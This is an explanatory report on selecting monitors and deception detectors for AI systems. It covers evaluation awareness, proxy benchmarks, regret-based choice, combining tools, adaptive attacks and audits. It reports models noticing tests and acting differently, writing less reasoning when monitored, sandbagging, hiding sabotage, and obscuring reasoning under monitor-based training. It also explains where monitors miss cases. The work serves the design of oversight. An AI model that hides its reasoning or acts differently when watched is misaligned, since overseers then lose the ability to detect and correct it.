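Even a realistic test may not show what a model does in normal use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one trial before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

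A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, either in direction or in size.

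*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles less well in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A team therefore can't correct its scores by assuming that models always behave better in tests.

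Test awareness matters for the ranking of tools if it affects some more than others, which seems likely. OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. This leaves less evidence for a judge that reads the reasoning, but not necessarily for a probe that reads activations. However, a probe may learn to rely on signs of a test that are absent in real use.

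### Building a better proxy

The formula suggests that effort is best spent raising $r$ by matching the proxy to the target. In the estimator study, tau was about 0.5 between short answers and long texts, which both test recall. That corresponds to an $r$ of 0.71 and an expected quality of 1.6 standard deviations, compared with roughly zero between short answers and faithfulness to a document.

A test can share a name with the failure it stands in for without matching it closely. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer between lies better than their own categories did, and that detectors trained on other kinds of lie could hardly catch sandbagging. So a team worried about an agent that hides sabotage would learn more from long records of tool use than from another set of trivia lies, even though both tests have "deception" in the title. The drawback is that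 a closely matched proxy assumes one form of the failure, so a set of realistic lies would be the wrong test for an agent that hides its sabotage without saying anything false.

Holding out whole datasets gives some protection against a wrong guess. The team trains and tunes every candidate on all its datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. If it splits each dataset at random instead, the same quirks of wording and format appear in both the training and test data, and a detector can score very well by learning them, as the fine-tuned lie detectors apparently did. Holding out datasets requires one training run per dataset, and each run has less data. Ten datasets with a thousand rows each give precise scores on ten kinds of failure, but the team still has only ten examples from which to predict performance on an eleventh.

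At least one dataset should stay out of the process until the team has made its choice. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good versions of a detector on 200 lies and 200 honest answers. For scores near chance, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.029. The expected maximum of 20 normal draws is 1.87, so if the errors are independent, the winner will look about

$$1.87 \times 0.029 \approx 0.05$$

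better than it is. Shared test items make the errors overlap, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. A hidden test has no such bias if the team uses it once. EleutherAI's battery of 28 distributions served partly as such a check. The cost is a dataset that took as much work as the others and contributes nothing to the tools. If the chosen tool fails on it and the team then makes repairs, the team needs a new one.

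### When different tools win different tests

A team with several proxies usually finds that no tool wins them all. It can choose the highest average, the highest worst score or the smallest worst regret, where regret on a test means the distance from the best tool on that test:

$$\text{regret}_{i,t} = \max_j s_{j,t} - s_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score of tool $i$ on test $t$. The table shows invented AUROCs for three lie detectors.

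| | Factual lies | Denied knowledge | Sabotage | Hidden goal | Average | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.56 | **0.77** | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Tool B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.54 | **0.10** |
| Tool C | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.69 | **0.60** | 0.27 |

Each rule leads to a different choice of tool. A has the best average because it does well on factual lies and denied knowledge, but it is 0.18 behind on sabotage. B is never more than 0.10 behind the best available tool. C has the highest worst score only because every tool is poor at detecting hidden goals and C is slightly better than the rest. With a few hundred examples, that lead of 0.04 could be noise, and choosing C would mean scoring 0.27 lower on factual lies.

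The average is the right guide if the four tests represent failures that the team considers equally likely and equally bad. If the team has no idea which test resembles the real failure, B is the safer choice. Among the uncertainty estimators tabulated earlier, for example, claim-conditioned probability has a worst regret of 0.08, while semantic density has a worst regret of 0.31.

A drawback of using regret is that adding a tool to the list can change the choice among the tools already on it. Suppose a vendor offers tool D, which scores 0.90 on hidden goals and 0.50 on the other three tests. The best score on hidden goals is now 0.90, and the worst regrets become 0.34 for A, 0.36 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.47 for D. The rule now switches to C, even though the team would never use D on its own. The list of candidates therefore needs as much thought as the list of tests.

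Low regret on known tests does not guarantee low regret on new ones. The persona detector from Al Zami and colleagues had the lowest maximum regret of the four detectors compared on Llama's lies, at 0.12, but an ordinary probe outperformed it on the contest's hidden sets.

### Combining tools

Tool D would be more useful as a partner. If a team runs two tools on every case and raises an alarm when either one does, the pair misses a case only when both miss it. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$,

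$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + c$$

where $c$ is the covariance of their misses, which is positive if they tend to miss the same cases.

A ranking of individual tools can favor the less useful one to add to a tool the team already has. Suppose the existing tool misses 20% of harmful cases. If the team adds a tool that misses the same cases, the pair still misses 20%. If it adds a tool that misses 40% of cases, independently of the first, the pair misses 8%.

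Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim apply this reasoning to probes in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. They compare a monitor's performance with and without access to a probe's scores, and rate the probe by the difference. They found weak but encouraging gains from existing deception probes. So a probe could rank below a prompted judge on every test and still be worth using alongside it.

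False alarms also add up. Two tools that each flag 1% of harmless cases flag up to 2% together, so a fair comparison would raise both thresholds until the pair flags 1%. The team also has to run both tools on every case. A cascade runs the second tool on fewer cases, but it still misses whatever its first stage confidently misses. Finally, $c$ is estimated from known failures. Two judges that read the model's reasoning may make different mistakes on those failures, yet both miss a new one because the model leaves the incriminating part out of its reasoning.

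### Attacks before the choice and checks after it

The injection classifier PIGuard did worse under adaptive attack, which is a good reason to attack the candidates before choosing one. The strength of the attack also matters. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that the measured miss rate of one former OpenAI monitor ranged from 0.5% to 20.8% depending on how far they had optimised attacks of a single type. Two vendors' miss rates are therefore comparable only if the same attackers spent the same effort on both products. A team that attacks only its favourite will also tend to reject it unfairly, because the others have had an easier test. Testing all the candidates equally multiplies the work by the number of candidates, so it makes sense to drop the plainly bad ones first.

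After deployment, the team can collect examples that were unavailable before. OpenAI tests its internal monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Recorded incidents are more realistic than staged cases, but they over-represent failures that somebody noticed. UK AISI used examples that people had found by hand to check a monitor that detects cheating. It treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss some cases.

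Random audits are of limited help in measuring misses when harmful cases are rare. Suppose again that one case in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor misses a tenth of those, so about one unflagged case in 100,000 is harmful. Staff who read 10,000 unflagged transcripts would expect to find 0.1 missed cases. If they found none, they would learn almost nothing about whether the monitor had missed a tenth of the harmful cases or half of them. If they also read flagged cases, they could get a good estimate of how often the monitor flags harmless work. To find misses, the team has to search where it expects them, for example in cases where another tool disagrees with the monitor.

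The choice also needs review whenever the monitored model changes. Taylor, a UK AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks that current oversight is fairly good and usually catches AIs that deliberately do bad things, but that today's researchers may be working on "easy-mode". If models write down less of what matters, a judge that now outperforms a probe could become the worse of the two, even if neither tool changes.

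### The case for taking the benchmark leader

All of this takes time and money, and the simplest alternative is to install whichever tool tops the benchmark. If benchmark scores correlate positively with performance on the target failure, that tool will on average beat one picked at random. Others can also check the benchmark result, whereas a team that designs its own tests may unknowingly favor the tool it already likes.

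The extra work is more useful when the candidate tools differ more in quality. With 46 tools, raising $r$ from 0.17 to 0.50 improves the chosen tool's expected true quality by about 0.73 standard deviations. If the tools' true AUROCs have a standard deviation of 0.02, that is a gain of 0.015, and the team might do better to work on something else. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the gain is 0.07. A team can't measure this spread on the unseen failure, but the spread on other safety-relevant tests gives some idea of it.

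The benchmark leader is a reasonable choice when the candidates use the same evidence and one uses it better, as with ordinary probes and probes built on autoencoder features. It is also reasonable when a mistake would do little harm and the team can swap tools later. The argument for picking the leader is much weaker when the team is choosing between a judge, a probe and a set of follow-up questions to catch a model that may be hiding something. These tools rely on different evidence, a benchmark can easily favour one kind, and the team may not learn that it chose badly until the failure has happened.

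### Heart-rhythm drugs and surrogate endpoints

Medicine has long used proxies, called surrogate endpoints. A trial may measure blood pressure or tumour size because counting deaths would take too long. The best-known warning about relying on such proxies is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the United States in 1987.

Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs to suppress the beats. In a pilot study comparing several of these drugs, encainide and flecainide did best, suppressing the extra beats in around 80% of patients, compared with 37% on placebo. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then took patients whose extra beats had already responded to a drug and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. According to the trial's 1991 report in the *New England Journal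 of Medicine*, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The ranking on the proxy was the reverse of the ranking on survival. Patients with extra beats were more likely to die, but that correlation didn't show what would happen when a drug suppressed the beats. The drugs did suppress them, but probably also provoked more dangerous rhythms. Something similar can happen when developers train a model against a monitor. Smith and colleagues warn that rewards based on a model's written reasoning may lead it to obscure that reasoning. The monitor would then flag the underlying behaviour less often, even though the behaviour continued.

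CAST was informative because deaths are unambiguous, and enough of them occurred within a year to settle the question with about 1,500 patients. The comparison breaks down here, because a safety team facing strategic deception has no such count and may disagree about what belongs in it. Medical researchers can also check a surrogate against survival across many trials of similar drugs, which lets them estimate something like $r$. A safety team rarely has that estimate. Finally, doctors could respond to the result by giving no drug, which turned out to be safer, whereas a team that loses faith in all its detectors would not usually be safer with none.
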